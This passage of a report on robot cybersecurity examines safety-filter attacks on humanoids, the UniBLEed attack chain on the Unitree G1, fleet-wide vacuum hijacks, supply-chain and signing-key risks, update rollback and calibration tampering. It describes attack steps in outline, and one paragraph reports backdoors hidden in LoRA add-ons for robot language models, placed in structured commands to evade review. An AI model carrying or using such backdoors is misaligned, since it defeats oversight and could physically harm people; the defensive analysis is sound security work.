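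Bao and colleagues first looked for such failures in simulation with a single obstacle, and found at least one for each of the seven filters. They chose the obstacle's position as well as the inserted goal, so this test shows that the attacks exist but not how common they are. Their table lists the closest approach in the tasks without an attack as 0.02 to 0.27 centimetres. If the unit is right, the robot was already nearly touching the obstacle.

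They then picked one attack at random for each filter and reproduced it on a Unitree G1, using only its upper body and a stationary obstacle. They report that the failures also occurred on the real robot. This rules out simulator quirks as the cause, but one scenario per filter is not enough to estimate a success rate.

The third experiment compared SIREN's search with random guessing in scenarios already known to be vulnerable, with 125 simulated trials of each method per scenario. In the results table, SIREN found 3,277 attacks and random guessing found 1,760. That is 1.86 times as many, which matches the introduction but not the abstract, where the figure is three times. The number of scenarios is 35 in the text but 40 in the table, and the table's success rates of 65.5% and 35.2% are correct only for 40. The counts combine collisions with cases where the robot merely got stuck.

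The random result is arguably more worrying, because if about a third of randomly chosen goals cause a failure in these scenarios, an ordinary user could cause one by accident. But the researchers chose these scenarios because they were vulnerable. They acknowledge that many others allow no attack and that they can't estimate the proportion. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that an attacker can "always" steer a robot with such a filter into failure.

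SIREN also assumes that the attacker can insert a task before the robot finishes its current one, but does not specify how. This is plausible in a warehouse, where a fleet service reorders jobs all day. The attacker must also know the filter and its settings, the positions of the obstacles and the robot's next task. An attacker could learn the settings by buying an identical robot, and much of the rest by watching the aisle.

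Precision is a harder requirement to meet. SIREN picks a point in space for the robot's hand, but a packer asks for a box, and the robot's software decides where the hand goes. On the G1, the researchers set up the sequence of goals themselves. Nobody has shown that a spoken request could put the hand in the right place, or that the attack would still work despite small errors in the robot's estimate of where the obstacles are. According to Bao and colleagues, the filters aren't yet standard on commercial humanoids, so the work is a warning to makers who plan to add them.

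They recommend not letting new tasks interrupt ones already scheduled, which reduces flexibility somewhat. A filter that predicted several steps ahead could avoid dead ends, but no one yet knows how to do this reliably for a humanoid. An independent stop would limit the harm from a wheeled robot, but a humanoid that stops suddenly may fall on someone. The warehouse operator could also have the arm return to a standard resting position after each job, so that the next job starts from the same place whatever the previous user asked for. The maker would have to ensure that the return movement was safe too.

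## What goes wrong where parts from different makers are joined?

A safety filter can obey its own rule and still let an arm hit a shelf, because its designers assumed the arm would arrive at a manageable speed. Similar problems arise throughout integration, the work of joining separate parts into one machine, because the makers of each part assume that another part has checked something. If neither part does the check, an attacker can exploit the gap even though both work as their makers intended.

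Here are four such assumptions in the warehouse robot:

| | One part relies on another to | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | deliver speed commands only from the navigation software | anyone who can publish a command drives the robot |
| Units | report scanner distances in metres | a driver that reports millimetres puts a person two metres away at 2,000, and the software ignores them as out of range |
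| Timing | keep sending fresh commands to the motor drives | after a software crash, the wheels keep turning at the last speed, unless the drives have a time limit |
| Limits | keep the arm slow near people | the drives carry out any speed the motors can reach |

The Hypershell exoskeleton is an example of the first kind. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found in the app's code that the secret for Bluetooth pairing was the device's motor version, which the maker's server would give to any logged-in user who asked about any device. Whoever wrote the server presumably assumed the version number was harmless, while the pairing code used it as a password. Exposing the secret made little difference because the exoskeleton accepted Bluetooth commands without any pairing.

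SROS2 authenticates and encrypts messages, but it relies on each program to put true data in them. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) describes an attack in which malicious code inside the robot's own software changes the data before SROS2 protects it, so SROS2 correctly authenticates and encrypts the altered data. The code also copies the robot's intended commands to the attacker's computer, where a simulated robot carries out the task as planned. The software that checks the robot's work receives false data showing the task going as planned, while the real robot follows the attacker's commands. The attacker must already have code on the robot, so the attack is a way to exploit and hide an earlier break-in.

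### UniBLEed

On 27 August 2026, Olivier Laflamme, who had also helped find the Go2's DDS flaw, published an attack he called UniBLEed. It gives an attacker within Bluetooth range root access to a Unitree G1 EDU humanoid. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes much of Laflamme's report. The attack had five steps:

1. The attacker asks the robot for its set-up data over Bluetooth. The robot answers any device in range, without pairing. The answer contains the robot's secret key, encrypted so that only Unitree's cloud service can read it.
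2. The attacker logs in to the cloud service with any free Unitree account and submits the encrypted key. The service decrypts it and sends it back without checking whether the account owns that robot.
3. With the key, the attacker passes the robot's Bluetooth login and makes it join a Wi-Fi network under the attacker's control.
4. Through a second flaw, CVE-2026-76639, the attacker learns where a vulnerable program sits in the robot's memory.
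5. The attacker sends that program more data than it has room for. The excess overwrites nearby memory, and the program runs the attacker's command as root.

Letting the robot give out its encrypted key was reasonable as long as the cloud service decrypted the key only for the owner. But the service apparently decrypted it for anyone who had the encrypted copy. The program in the last step relied on the Bluetooth login to keep out anyone who would send it malformed data. Unitree both sells the robot and runs the cloud service, so buying everything from one maker evidently doesn't remove the problem.

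In July 2026 Unitree broke the attack chain with a single repair, making its cloud service check that the account owned the robot. Owners didn't have to install anything. According to The Hacker News, an attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot or a key obtained earlier. Anyone who collected keys before July could presumably still use them. According to Modern Robotics, firmware 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, reportedly also blocks the chain, but Laflamme hasn't checked it.

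The ownership check does not protect against CVE-2026-76639, which someone on the robot's network can also exploit on its own. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026) attributes it to three weaknesses: a bridge that passes network messages into DDS without a login, a key that every program on the robot can read, and a chatbot upload function that can write files outside its own folder. INCIBE lists its severity as 8.7 out of 10, while VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* gives the better-known Bluetooth chain 7.7 and rates it as harder to carry out.

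A hijacked G1 could also attack another G1 within Bluetooth range. Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots, according to Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), but he tested the spread on only two, in one room. Paganini reasonably worries about warehouses and campuses where dozens of these robots work close together, but a test with two robots can't show how far an infection would travel or how often it would fail to spread. Laflamme also says that the ownership check blocks the method of spread he demonstrated, presumably because the hijacked robot needed the cloud service to decrypt its neighbour's key.

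Unitree's robots had an earlier flaw at the same join. NVD's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) describes how an attacker setting up a robot's Wi-Fi over Bluetooth could enter malicious text that the robot would run as a command with root access. The flaw affected two robot dogs, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1, because all four share firmware. Researchers had also reported a problem on the cloud side before. In a 2025 talk summary on the website of CCC, the hacker association behind the Chaos Communication Congress, Qu and colleagues claimed that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

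### How one flaw reaches a whole fleet

UniBLEed required the attacker to be near a robot, but in two cases involving robot vacuums, the attacker got in remotely through the makers' cloud.

Shark vacuums receive commands from their owners' phones through Amazon's cloud service. Each vacuum has a certificate that proves its identity. Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares each vacuum's place in the cloud to a private inbox. A certificate should open only its own vacuum's inbox, but SharkNinja, the maker, set access rules so broad that some certificates opened the inbox of every Shark vacuum in the same Amazon region. Many vacuums would use root access to run a command left there. A researcher called tokay0 extracted the certificate from his own vacuum and used it to take control of another model he had bought. The Hacker News' *Unpatched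 Shark Vacuum Flaw Could Let Attackers Control Other Vacuums Region-Wide* (2026) reports that he drove it around while watching through its camera.

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he built an app using an AI coding assistant (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). When the app contacted DJI's servers, thousands of other people's vacuums responded too. In *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, Digitpatrox's repost of The Verge's original report, Azdoufal said he could steer the vacuums, watch and listen through their cameras and see floor plans of the homes, and that he had tested the camera access with a friend.

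Headlines about large numbers of hijacked vacuums mix up three different figures. The table lists these figures separately and adds the Hookii lawnmower, whose fleet shared a password.

| | Seen | Apparently reachable | Known to have been controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region in 24 hours | 673,816 that gave a reply linked to the command feature | one vacuum besides the source of the certificate, both tokay0's own |
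| DJI Romo | about 7,000 | about 7,000, by Azdoufal's account | his own, plus a test with a friend |
| Hookii | 267 | 267 | the researchers' own mower |

The Hacker News says tokay0 observed 673,816 Shark vacuums replying, and Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* says they answered a command probe. He didn't take control of them, and he thinks the true number is higher. The count covers only potential victims, since a vacuum could be open to attack even if its own certificate had the correct, narrow permissions, as the second vacuum he tested did. It isn't clear whether SharkNinja had corrected the permissions at some point or got them wrong later, because The Hacker News says this vacuum had newer firmware and CyberInsider says older. An attacker would have needed only one badly configured certificate per region, so correct permissions on some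 vacuums wouldn't have protected many owners.

Reports also differ on how many Romo vacuums were affected. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* gives 6,700, and PetaPixel's *Someone Remotely Accessed the Cameras in 7,000 DJI Robot Vacuums* (2026) rounds this up to 7,000. TechSpot gives a total of more than 10,000 DJI devices.

Both makers could make repairs centrally. SharkNinja fixed the permissions on 20 July 2026, a week after tokay0 went public and more than four months after he first contacted the company. Amazon already offers its customers an automatic check for this mistake, which it rates critical, so SharkNinja could have found the problem itself. DJI released updates and paid a researcher 30,000 dollars, but according to SlashGear some concerns remained, including a way to view video without the security PIN. According to Modern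 Robotics, there is no known public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw.

Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State calls the Shark case "a classic authentication-versus-authorisation failure" (quoted in Rogerson, 2026, *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*). Authentication checks who is making a request, and authorisation checks what they are allowed to do. Amazon's service correctly identified tokay0's vacuum but then let it send commands to other people's vacuums.

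Hookii's fleet had no such separation, because every mower logged in with the same password. Suppose each of the 267 mowers had a 1% chance of leaking its password in a given year. If each had its own password, an attacker would get into two or three mowers a year on average. Because they shared one, there would be a 93% chance (1 − 0.99²⁶⁷) of at least one leak, which would give the attacker access to all 267. The real chance is close to 100%, since an attacker can buy a mower and read the password from it.

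Makers also distribute shared keys in phone apps. *A Measurement Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Embodied AI Mobile Applications* (2026) examined an app that was supposed to prove its identity to the robot with a private key. The maker had put the key in the app's installation file, so everyone who downloaded the app had it, and an attacker on the robot's network could use it to send movement commands. Some makers share a cloud platform with unrelated companies. The window cleaner's data leak, which Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw only once, exposed the product description of another company's air conditioner on the same platform.

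In the warehouse, the fleet service needs a credential that can command every robot. This credential should be kept only on the fleet server, because if each robot has a copy, a thief who steals one robot can command the whole fleet.

### Parts that arrive compromised

An operator can set every permission correctly and still install a part that an attacker has altered. Altering a part before it reaches the operator is called a supply-chain attack. In the SolarWinds attack, a well-known example outside robotics, attackers got into many organisations through a software company's updates.

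Robot software is a good target for malicious packages because it combines packages from many authors. In an SROS2 experiment by Sakib, Romano Martinez and colleagues, a malicious package stole a vehicle's security keys. Sabouri describes the package as an altered copy of the security program that creates the keys. When the owner set up the folder that holds the vehicle's keys and certificates, the program copied the secrets and sent them out in DNS queries, the requests computers send to look up internet addresses. Many firewalls let those requests through.

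Gong and colleagues report that an attacker with the stolen keys could send false control or sensor messages that led to unsafe behaviour. Switching on SROS2 therefore exposed the keys. At that point the owner creates many keys at once, often on an engineer's laptop, which also helps the attacker. If the stolen files include the owner's signing key, the attacker can issue certificates for new programs with any permissions, and replacing one program's key won't help.

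This was a research demonstration, and it worked only if the owner first installed the altered package. The basic idea appeared earlier in *Credential Masquerading and OpenSSL Spy* (2019), which described how an attacker could alter OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, on a vehicle running ROS 2 to obtain its keys. In its example, someone borrows a self-driving car at night while the owner sleeps. That attacker needed access to the vehicle, but a malicious package can reach everyone who installs it.

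AI models have their own supply chain. Developers often adapt a large language model with a LoRA, a small add-on file that changes its behaviour, and many download these files from strangers. Gong and colleagues describe work that hid backdoors in such add-ons for robots running ROS 2. Poisoning the structured commands that the model produces was more reliable than poisoning its plain-language reasoning, because the backdoor survived the translation into robot commands. A maker who checks the model's explanations for signs of tampering may therefore miss the backdoor.

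Bought-in hardware is harder to inspect. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a sensor with a hidden backdoor that lets an attacker control or spy on a vehicle. The survey recommends hardware attestation, a cryptographic check that a component is genuine and unaltered. Attestation can detect a swapped part or changed firmware, but it wouldn't catch a backdoor that the supplier built in from the start, because the part would still be in its original state.

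### The system integrator

To install robots, a factory usually hires a system integrator, a company that connects a robot arm from one maker to a gripper from another, adds a safety scanner from a third and links everything to the plant's network. Each maker tests its own part, but only the integrator can test the combination.

A sensible adjustment to the scanner can make the arm unsafe. Suppose dust keeps stopping the arm, so the integrator sets the scanner to wait for more sweeps before it reacts. On the Keyence scanner described earlier, that can raise the response time from 80 milliseconds to 1.4 seconds. If the arm then needs 0.4 seconds to stop, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers about 0.8 metres before the arm stops with the shorter response time, and 2.9 metres with the longer one. A protective field that was large enough before the change may now be two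 metres too short, even though the scanner still passes its own tests.

Tooling causes similar trouble. If the integrator fits a new gripper but leaves the stored tool weight at zero, the arm miscalculates its lifting force, just as it would if an attacker had changed the number. Many arms that work beside people detect collisions by comparing expected and measured force, so the error can also cause false stops or make the arm slower to detect contact with a person. The emergency stop can also create a hazard if it cuts power to a gripper that needs power to hold its load, because the gripper then drops it. An attacker who learns of such a mistake can exploit it without altering anything, for instance by triggering the stop when someone is standing under the load.

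The integrator's network choices matter most to an outside attacker. A robot's maker may expect its controller to be on an isolated network, and the factory's IT staff may expect each machine to have its own protection. When the integrator connects the controller to the office network so that managers can see production figures, neither expectation holds, and a break-in like the one on the ABB arm becomes possible from an office computer. An integrator who uses the same password at 20 factories also creates a fleet with a shared credential, even if the robots come from 20 different makers.

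It can also be unclear who should respond to an attack. The thesis *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* describes Akerbeltz, demonstration ransomware for the UR3, a small arm made by Universal Robots. After gaining root access, the researchers disabled the default safety configuration, changed the password, blocked outside connections for controlling the arm and encrypted the programs stored on it. In a factory, the integrator often writes those programs, so the arm's maker could replace the control box but not the programs. The team says it presented the attack to Universal Robots in December 2019, the third time it had tried to disclose it. It then published a video in the hope that the maker or its "associated value chain" would react. The demonstration is too old to show how secure the company's current arms are.

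Nobody knows how common integrators' mistakes are. A protective field that is too short, for example, may exist in only one factory, so it gets no CVE, and the people who could report it have little reason to.

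## How do updates, repairs and remote service open a robot to attack?

The integrator is usually the first outsider to get full access to a robot, and others get it later in the robot's working life. They need this access to do their jobs, so an attacker can get in by posing as one of them, stealing a password from them or using something they left behind.

| Stage | Who gains privileged access | What can go wrong later |
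|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | installer or integrator | factory passwords and test accounts keep working |
| Operation | remote support staff | their connection stays open after the contract ends |
| Repair | technician | false calibration or an altered part stays in the robot |
| Refurbishing | refurbisher | the robot is sold with hidden software |
| Resale or disposal | next owner | the old owner's maps, Wi-Fi password and fleet credentials are still in memory |

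### The tunnel in the Go1

Unitree's Go1, a robot dog released in 2021, came with an undocumented remote-access service called CloudSail. *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by the security group AHA!, reports that CloudSail started along with the robot and opened a tunnel, a connection that lets an outside computer reach a device behind a firewall. Anyone with a valid management key could use the tunnel.

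Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, who later found the Bluetooth flaw in several Unitree robots, obtained such a key. CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1* reports that they could list the connected robots, open their control pages without a password and watch through their cameras. They counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected to the service and could have been attacked, some at universities such as MIT and Princeton. According to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), they tested the flaw on each other's robot dogs. An attacker could also have used the tunnel to reach other computers on the robot's network.

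Unitree calls this a vulnerability, not a backdoor, in a statement published in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*. The company says that hackers illegally obtained the key, which an outside cloud provider stored, and that the service existed to demonstrate remote control to customers. It also says that the Go1 is offline unless the customer connects it, and that Unitree can't have hidden the program because anyone could log in with the factory password and find the files. The last argument is weak, since few owners would look and a factory password is itself a security problem. Unitree's intent is harder to judge. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether the service was a deliberate surveillance tool or the result of sloppy programming.

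The researchers first reported their suspicions to Unitree in December 2023. After they published their findings in March 2025, Unitree replaced the key within days, and it says it shut down the whole service on 29 March. Unitree's central control of the service had exposed every connected Go1, but it also let the company protect them all without owners installing an update. But the CloudSail program remains on a robot unless someone has removed it, and AHA! recommends disabling it in case Unitree issues another key.

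### What the G1 sends to its maker

Makers also use remote connections to collect telemetry, the measurements a robot regularly sends about its own condition. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) recorded ten minutes of a Unitree G1's telemetry in September 2025, capturing the messages just before the robot encrypted them. They contained battery readings, the robot's tilt and heading, the position and temperature of its joints, and a list of the programs it was running. The robot was set to send a report every five minutes. He found no consent request, no way to opt out and no sign to people nearby that the robot was sending data.

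The recording isn't enough to support his claim that the G1 is an espionage platform. The G1 has microphones, cameras and software for streaming video to the cloud, so it could send sound and pictures. But in a shorter paper on the robot, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't confirm from their limited inspection that it did.

The amount of data also makes continuous streaming unlikely. The report gives 187,378 bytes sent to the main server in ten minutes, an average of about 2,500 bits per second. That is too little for video and less than phone-quality speech normally needs. The report also gives a rate of 1.03 million bits per second, which would have produced about 77 million bytes in that time, but this may be a momentary speed during a transmission. Neither figure covers the robot's voice assistant, which used a separate connection.

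Unitree replied that its robots are offline by default and, once connected, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Most of the recorded data fits that description, though joint positions arguably go beyond it. Unitree also says the data goes to Singapore or local servers, while Mayoral-Vilches places the servers he observed in China. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026) mentions no full independent audit that has settled the dispute.

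Incoming traffic on such connections matters more for the robot's own security than outgoing traffic. One of the two programs that Mayoral-Vilches observed contacting the servers also handles updates and receives commands. The private key for logging in to the servers was in a file that every program on the robot could read and change. He had an AI agent prepare a login with the key but didn't let the login go through, so he hasn't shown what an attacker could do with the key.

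### The case for remote access

If the warehouse arm starts dropping boxes, a support engineer who can log in might read the records and correct a setting within an hour, while a visit could take days. Remote access also lets the maker close a security hole before attackers find it. Hannover Messe's *The Robot is stuck in the Net* (2026) argues that disconnecting robots would lose many of their productivity gains, and recommends replacing improvised remote access with controlled connections that leave a record.

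Even a controlled remote connection can give an attacker privileged access to the robot. In *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends virtual private networks, which encrypt remote connections, but warns that they are only as secure as the devices connected to them. If malware infects a support engineer's laptop, the attacker can use the engineer's connection.

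An operator can reduce the risk by keeping the connection closed until someone in the warehouse opens it. If support staff need two hours a month, the robot is reachable about 0.3% of the time, whereas the Go1's tunnel was open whenever the robot was online. However, someone must be on site to open the connection whenever support is needed, even at two in the morning.

### How a robot checks an update

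With signed updates, a robot can check that new software came from its maker:

1. The maker computes a hash of the update, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
2. The maker signs the hash with a private key.
3. The robot computes the hash of the file it received.
4. The robot uses the maker's public key to check that the signature matches this hash, and installs the update only if it does.

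The public key can check signatures but not create them, so an attacker who extracts it from a robot can't sign anything.

Some makers use a checksum instead, which detects accidental damage but not tampering. IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) reports that only a 16-bit checksum protected the software of the Hypershell exoskeleton. An attacker can change the software and calculate a new checksum, because calculating one takes no secret key. The HOBOT window cleaner didn't check its updates at all and downloaded them over an unencrypted connection.

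Software keeps the maker's valid signature even after someone finds a flaw in it, so an attacker can reinstall an old version to bring the flaw back. If version 8 of the warehouse robot's software closes a security hole in version 7, the attacker can reopen it by installing version 7 again. Laflamme and Peng used an old version to get into their own Go2 this way. To prevent this, the robot can store a minimum version number in memory that only allows the number to increase, and refuse any software below it. After installing version 8, it would raise the minimum to 8 and refuse version 7.

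Refusing old versions is inconvenient if version 8 makes the arm shake, because the operator can't go back to version 7. Makers can therefore give each version a separate security number, raise it only after fixing a serious vulnerability, and have the robot refuse only versions with a lower number. Refusing old versions also doesn't stop an attacker from blocking version 8 and keeping the robot on version 7. To detect this, the robot would need a signed statement of the latest version that expires after, say, a week, so that it can raise an alarm if no new statement arrives in time.

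Secure start-up repeats the signature check each time the robot is switched on. A small program built into the processor checks the bootloader, the program that loads the operating system. The bootloader then checks the operating system, which can check the robot's other programs. An error early in this chain undermines every later check. Mayoral-Vilches cites a flaw in U-Boot, a common bootloader, that lets someone who has altered the robot's storage run code before the checks begin. The G1 is vulnerable only if it uses an affected version, and he doesn't establish that it does.

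Secure start-up doesn't stop an attacker from taking over a program that is already running, which is how the network attacks worked. It also wouldn't have blocked the Go1's tunnel, because Unitree installed the tunnel itself. An attacker who controls the robot may be able to prevent repairs, too. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that someone using the Bluetooth flaw could plant a program that secretly blocks new software from being installed.

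### A stolen signing key

If an attacker steals the maker's private signing key, every robot that trusts that key will accept the attacker's updates, and secure start-up will run them. An attacker can get the same result without the key by adding malicious code to an update before the maker signs it.

Replacing a stolen signing key is difficult. The maker can send out a new public key in an update signed with the stolen key, but the attacker can do the same. If the old public key is permanently stored in the processor, someone may have to replace the circuit board in every robot. Makers can prepare by giving each robot a second public key and keeping the matching private key offline.

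Makers can also require more than one signature on each update. Suppose each signing key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a year and the thefts are independent. If an update needs signatures from any two of three keys, the chance that an attacker can sign a malicious update that year falls from 1% to about 0.03%. If the maker keeps all three keys on the same computer, the extra signatures add almost no protection.

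### Why a released patch may not be installed

On 11 May 2026, Universal Robots released details of a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs many of its arms. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) rates its severity 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in the Dashboard Server, a service that other computers can use to control the arm. The service passed text it received to the operating system without removing characters that have a special meaning there, so an attacker could hide a command in the text. The attacker needed no password, but the service had to be switched on and within the attacker's reach.

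Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, told SecurityWeek that these arms are generally not exposed to the internet (*Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, 2026). However, their factory networks often have few internal barriers, so an intruder on one machine could reach an entire fleet. CISA had received no reports of attacks using the flaw when it published its advisory on 14 May.

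Version 5.25.1 fixes the flaw, but to install it on a working arm, a factory has to stop production, back up the arm's programs and settings, and repeat the safety tests afterward. Universal Robots' *Software Updates* warns that an update can change how the robot moves. An older release, version 3.2, made the arms more sensitive to force at the same safety setting, which could cause extra stops in some applications. Tommi, a user on the company's forum, described losing the arm's stored safe home position during an upgrade. One user's account doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to test an arm again before letting people near it.

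If a factory stops for maintenance once every 13 weeks, a patch released at a random time will wait six and a half weeks on average to be installed. Meanwhile, Universal Robots recommends putting the arms behind a firewall, switching off the Dashboard Server if nobody uses it, and otherwise limiting which computers can connect. These are good measures, but a factory that controls its arms through the Dashboard Server can't switch it off.

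Staying on old software isn't consistently safer or more dangerous, as three problems in PolyScope 5 show:

| Problem | Affected versions | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-8153 | all before 5.25.1 | 5.25.1 |
| An outside connection can make the arm move if someone has opened a port | 5.17.0 to 5.25.0, except long-term-support versions | 5.25.1 |
| A joint of a UR20 or UR30 arm can fail catastrophically | 5.15.0 to 5.21.0 | 5.21.2 or later, which can detect a potential failure |

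A factory that had stayed on version 5.14 would have avoided the unwanted movement and the versions named in the joint warning, but would still have had the critical security flaw. Some older versions still receive fixes. Universal Robots' *Release note Software version 5.12.x.x* (2026) describes a bug fix from April 2026. But the security advisory, published a month later, lists every version before 5.25.1 as affected, so an operator can run software that the maker still maintains and remain vulnerable.

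### Nine years after the first robot study

In 2017, the security company IOActive examined more than a dozen robots from makers including Universal Robots and SoftBank, and found nearly 50 flaws. Many were basic, such as services that required no login and updates that were not signed. In 2026, IOActive studied three consumer robots with Alias Robotics and reported the same kinds of flaw. According to IOActive, the main change is that attackers now have AI to help them.

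In IOActive's view, robot makers' responses had not improved much either. IOActive contacted six makers in 2017, and four replied. Two promised repairs but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix.

The first study included industrial arms and the second covered only consumer robots, so this comparison doesn't show that robot security has failed to improve. Universal Robots' responses to two flaws show some progress. In 2018, CISA published a warning about a flaw in the company's robots that IOActive had presented, which was also rated 9.8. The company's advice then included letting only trusted people near the control box. In 2026, the company had a fixed version ready when it announced the Dashboard Server flaw, and it thanked the researcher who had reported it.

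### A false zero position

False calibration can make a robot move wrongly even when every protection described so far is working. A joint sensor outputs a raw number *n*, and the software calculates the angle as *s*(*n* − *n*₀), where *s* is the angle per unit and *n*₀ is the reading at the zero position. If a technician stores a false *n*₀ after replacing a motor, every angle the software calculates for that joint is wrong by the same amount.

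Suppose the error is two degrees at the shoulder and the warehouse arm is extended to 80 centimetres. The hand is then about 2.8 centimetres from where the software calculates it to be. A movement planned to pass a shelf with two centimetres to spare can hit it. The controller doesn't correct the error, because the calculated angle matches its target. The arm's AI model might detect the hand's offset in the camera image and adjust, but any forbidden zones calculated from the joint angles would still be in the wrong place.

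A wrong wheel radius has a similar effect. If the stored radius is 8 centimetres but the true radius is 10, the software turns the wheels at 18.75 radians per second to drive at 1.5 metres per second. The robot then drives at almost 1.9 metres per second, but the speed it calculates from the wheels' rotation is still 1.5. Comparing successive laser scans could expose the error.

Quarta and colleagues prepared false calibration files for the ABB arm but didn't run them. An attacker needs access to the settings, which a repair technician already has. The maker can't sign one calibration file for all its robots, because the correct values differ between machines and change with each repair. The robot could require a technician's personal signature on every new file, but the signature would only identify who made the change. To check the values, someone has to move the joint to a known position,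 such as one indicated by a pin or a mark on the arm, and compare the calculated angle with the known one.

A safety checksum, a short code calculated from the robot's safety settings, can reveal that a setting has changed when the operator compares it with a written record. However, in the notes for version 3.2, Universal Robots warned that the update could change the checksum even though the safety values stayed the same. An operator who expects this may not question a real change to the settings made at the same time.

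Replacement parts carry similar risks because many contain their own software and settings. A used scanner may still be set to the protective field of its previous machine, and a motor drive may contain old software with a known flaw. Mayoral-Vilches notes that the plug-in connectors in the G1's chest make repairs easier but could also let someone insert a malicious device. He identified this risk by taking the robot apart, but didn't build such a device. Hardware attestation helps against counterfeit parts, but it lets the maker exclude independent repairers and doesn't show whether a genuine part is calibrated correctly.

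### End of support and the next owner

A robot's motors may work for years after its software stops receiving fixes. The G1 that Mayoral-Vilches examined in 2025 used ROS 2 Foxy, a version released in 2020 that lost official support in May 2023. A maker can fix old software itself, but it has to find and adapt each fix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* warns that a significant share of factory equipment may no longer have vendor support. It also predicts that AI models such as Anthropic's Mythos will lead to a wave of urgent patches, including for devices that factories can't take offline. Laws can require a minimum support period, but someone may buy a used robot after that period has ended.

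A refurbisher may have the robot for days with full access and nobody watching. The next owner can't rely on a factory reset to remove anything left behind, because the reset is a program that an attacker may have changed. In 2018, IOActive demonstrated ransomware that disabled the reset on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots. Installing the maker's signed software from another computer is safer, but it may not replace the separate software in the motor drives and scanner.

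Before selling the warehouse robot, the operator has to erase its memory, which contains a map of the building and credentials for the fleet service. The operator also has to cancel those credentials on the fleet server, in case a technician copied them earlier. The new owner has to make sure that the seller's account no longer controls the robot. A previous owner of a G1, for example, could still have the linked account or old key that the UniBLEed attack now requires.

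## How does physical damage differ from the loss of data or money?

An attacker who gets into a robot through an old account or a false update can copy its maps, lock its programs for ransom or drive it into someone. For the warehouse robot, the possible losses compare like this:

| Loss | Can anyone undo it? | How fast? | Who bears it? | Do backups help? | Is the cause easy to find? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
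| Stolen maps or video | no | minutes to months | the operator and the people filmed | no | only if someone kept network records |
| Locked programs | usually | minutes to hours | the operator | yes | yes, the attacker asks for money |
| Diverted payment | sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | minutes | the operator, bank or insurer | no | fairly, because banks keep records |
| Broken robot or shelf | by repair or replacement | under a second to months | the operator or insurer | only for the software | often not |
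| Injured person | often only in part | under a second | the injured person | no | often not |

Neither data theft nor physical injury can be undone. But the operator can limit what a thief can do with stolen information, for example by changing a password or moving a valuable stock of goods, and has no comparable way to help a packer with a crushed hand.

Backups can even be misleading after a collision. If a robot's arm hits a steel shelf and bends, the operator can restore its software within an hour, but the restored calibration will describe the arm as it was before the collision.

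The cause of a collision is hard to establish because an attack can look like an accident, and an intruder with root access may have deleted or falsified the robot's records. Investigators could mistake an attack for an accident, so published counts probably miss more physical attacks than ransom demands.

The company that buys a robot also decides how much to spend on securing it, and it loses money if an attacker locks the robot's programs. A packer injured by the robot made neither decision. Compensation moves some of the cost of the injury back to the company, but only if someone can show what happened.

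### Speed, energy and stopping distance

A robot of mass *m* moving at speed *v* carries kinetic energy of ½*mv*². If it starts braking after a delay *t* and then slows at a steady rate *a*, it travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before it stops. Suppose the warehouse robot weighs 300 kilograms with its load, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Energy | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
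|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 338 J | 0.30 m | 0.75 m | 1.05 m |
| 3 m/s | 1,350 J | 0.60 m | 3.00 m | 3.60 m |

Doubling the robot's speed quadruples both its kinetic energy and its braking distance, so an attacker who removes a speed limit can turn a near miss into a serious collision. If a person steps out two metres ahead, the robot stops with 95 centimetres to spare at its normal speed. At twice that speed, it hits them at about 2.2 metres per second with about 720 joules of energy, more than twice what it has at normal speed before braking.

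The whole event takes about 0.74 seconds, too little time for a bystander to find and press an emergency stop. By contrast, someone who notices a fraudulent bank transfer can still call the bank.

A robot's kinetic energy is only a rough guide to the injury it can cause. A robot that knocks a person aside transfers only part of its energy to them. A slow robot may have little kinetic energy and still crush someone against a wall, because its motors keep pushing after contact.

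### When switching off is dangerous

Cutting power to an infected office computer may lose some work, but it rarely hurts anybody. Cutting power to a robot is harmless only if the robot then reaches a safe state, a condition it can stay in without endangering people. For example, a moving warehouse robot that loses power would keep rolling unless its wheel brakes engaged automatically.

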